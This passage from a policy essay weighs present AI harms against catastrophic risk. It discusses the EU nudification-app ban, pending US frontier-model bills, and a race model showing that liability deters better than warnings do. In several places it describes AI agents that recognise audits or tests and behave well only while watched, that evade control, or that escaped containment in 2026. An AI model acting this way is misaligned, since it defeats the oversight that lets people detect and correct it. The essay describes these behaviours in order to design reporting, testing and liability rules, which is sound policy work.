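That ordering depends on the danger being remote, and later evidence has weakened Brookings' reasons for thinking it is. In July 2025, Brookings found "not a shred of evidence" that agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. In November 2026, METR concluded that AI's help with research probably explained most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress. Resources are still limited, but that is no longer a clear reason to prioritise present harms.

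Brauner and Chan (2023), who helped to draft the statement on extinction and collect signatures for it, reject the choice between addressing present harms and future ones. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, they argue that both share root causes. One is that developers can't reliably make systems behave as intended. A system used in American health care was meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but it used past spending as a measure of need and so discriminated against Black patients. The other cause is competition combined with weak accountability. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgement with AI to be more efficient and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud.

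Problems with the same cause can't always be fixed in the same way. An audit could have caught the hospital's mistake because the numbers were there to check, but an agent that recognised an audit might behave well until it was over. Brauner and Chan acknowledge that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction.

The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini places AI takeover on the same spectrum as the harms people already worry about. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), which he wrote in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, he describes takeover as an extension of those worries to much more capable models. He wants people who fear a takeover to talk to the public about risks it is willing to hear about, such as mass phishing and surveillance, and to argue later about how frightened everyone should be.

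Trippenbach and colleagues recommend a similar strategy, based on a survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Participants saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. The method only ranks messages against one another, so the lowest-ranked theme might still persuade people, and the survey took place before the escapes of 2026. Still, such an alliance is a sensible way to win support for rules that both sides want. But campaigners mislead people if they let them believe that lost jobs or harmful chatbots are themselves evidence of a coming takeover.

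### Laws against each kind of harm

"Nudification" apps use AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. A European Union ban on them, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The harm is easy to picture, its victims are obvious and almost nobody defends it, so legislators could agree to ban it without a theory of how AI will develop.

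The ban would do nothing about a misaligned agent. It was also part of a wider amendment that postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Strong feeling about one use of AI evidently did not stop legislators from delaying rules for others.

In the United States, three proposals to regulate the most advanced models were still pending in early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion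 draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The European Union had a much smaller task than Congress, so the contrast between them doesn't show that only ordinary harms lead to laws. The EU was amending an existing law to ban one type of app, while Congress would have to build a regulator from nothing and set up a system for approving models. Still, the contrast fits Birkland's account, in which visible damage makes agreement easier. Because of the bills, politicians now have proposals ready if a worse incident occurs, as they did in 1989.

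Support for such measures may not depend on fear of catastrophe. Participants in the first round of Engagious' focus groups backed all six policies they heard about, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

### Measures that serve both aims

Some rules would help against fraud and accidents as well as dangerous agents, while others would help with only one of these problems.

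| Measure | Against accidents and crime | Against catastrophe from agents |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Engineers and police learn of faults and tricks sooner | Outsiders learn of escapes, if the rules cover harmless ones |
| Outside testing | Testers find unreliable systems before people depend on them | Testers look for agents that evade control, though an agent may recognise the test |
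| Liability | Victims get compensation, and carelessness costs more | Developers have reason to prevent smaller failures, but nobody could collect after a takeover |
| A ban on nudification apps | Fewer people can make fake nudes | No effect |
| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | Little effect on fraud that existing models already make possible | Researchers have more time to find and correct unwanted aims |

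Reporting rules serve both aims only if they are written for both. A duty to report deaths and financial losses would have covered the crash in Tempe, but it would not cover an agent that got past a restriction and did no damage. The rules could require AI developers to report every serious breach of containment, just as American mines report harmless roof falls.

Liability may matter most for whether a warning changes what companies do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model of a race to build artificial general intelligence to argue that a limited disaster would not slow the race by itself. In a simplified version, two companies compete for a prize worth *W*, and the loser gets nothing. Whichever company leads has a probability *p* of causing a disaster that costs each of them *D*:

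*advantage of leading = (W − pD) − (0 − pD) = W*

The harm from a disaster doesn't change the advantage of leading, because a company suffers it whether it leads or follows. Suppose the prize for leading is worth 100 and the chance of disaster is 10%. If a frightening incident convinces both companies that they would each lose 600 in a disaster rather than 200, the value of leading falls from 80 to 40 and the value of following falls from −20 to −60, so leading is still better by 100.

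The warning can also speed up the race. If a company estimates its own risk at 10% and its rival's at 20%, the same warning raises the advantage of leading from 120 to 160, because losing to a careless rival now looks worse. A penalty that falls only on the company responsible can instead deter racing. If both companies' risks are 10% and the penalty is 1,200, the expected penalty is 120, more than the prize is worth.

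The model assumes that somebody will win the race and that companies care only about these payoffs. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 shows that a company will sometimes stop work after an incident even without a penalty, though eleven days is a short time in a long race. The SAFE AI Act would bring the law closer to the model's remedy by making developers liable for their AI models' unintended actions against third parties. It seems designed for events like the break-in at Hugging Face, and a developer would have to pay even if the agents had no lasting aim of their own. But a penalty deters a company only if the company expects that it will survive to pay and that a court will survive to collect, so liability would have to deter companies by penalizing the smaller failures that come before a catastrophe.

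### When ordinary harms fall

When a harm draws attention to AI risk, that attention can fade once the harm subsides. Shigenaka describes the economist Anthony Downs's "issue attention cycle", in which a problem suddenly becomes prominent, stays so for a short time and then fades from public view. If people come to fear AI because of fraud, they may relax when banks get better at stopping fraud, even though agents behave no differently. BP's managers made this kind of mistake when they took a falling injury rate as a sign that their refineries would not explode. No study seems to have tested whether the public makes the same mistake about AI.

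How much a fall in harm should reassure us depends on its cause. Suppose fraud drops because banks start delaying suspicious transfers. Anna, the imaginary forecaster, might think this 50% likely in a world heading for catastrophe and 55% likely in one that isn't, since a society that can fix its banks may be better at handling other dangers. Her estimate of the chance of catastrophe would then fall from 5% to about 4.6%. If fraud dropped because AI had stopped improving, she could reasonably lower her estimate much further.

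A drop in reports of agents breaking rules would be more relevant to catastrophic risk than a drop in fraud, but it could mean that companies had stopped looking or that agents had learned to recognise tests. To rule out these explanations, a regulator would need a record of how many runs each company had searched and how often its monitors caught breaches that testers had planted.
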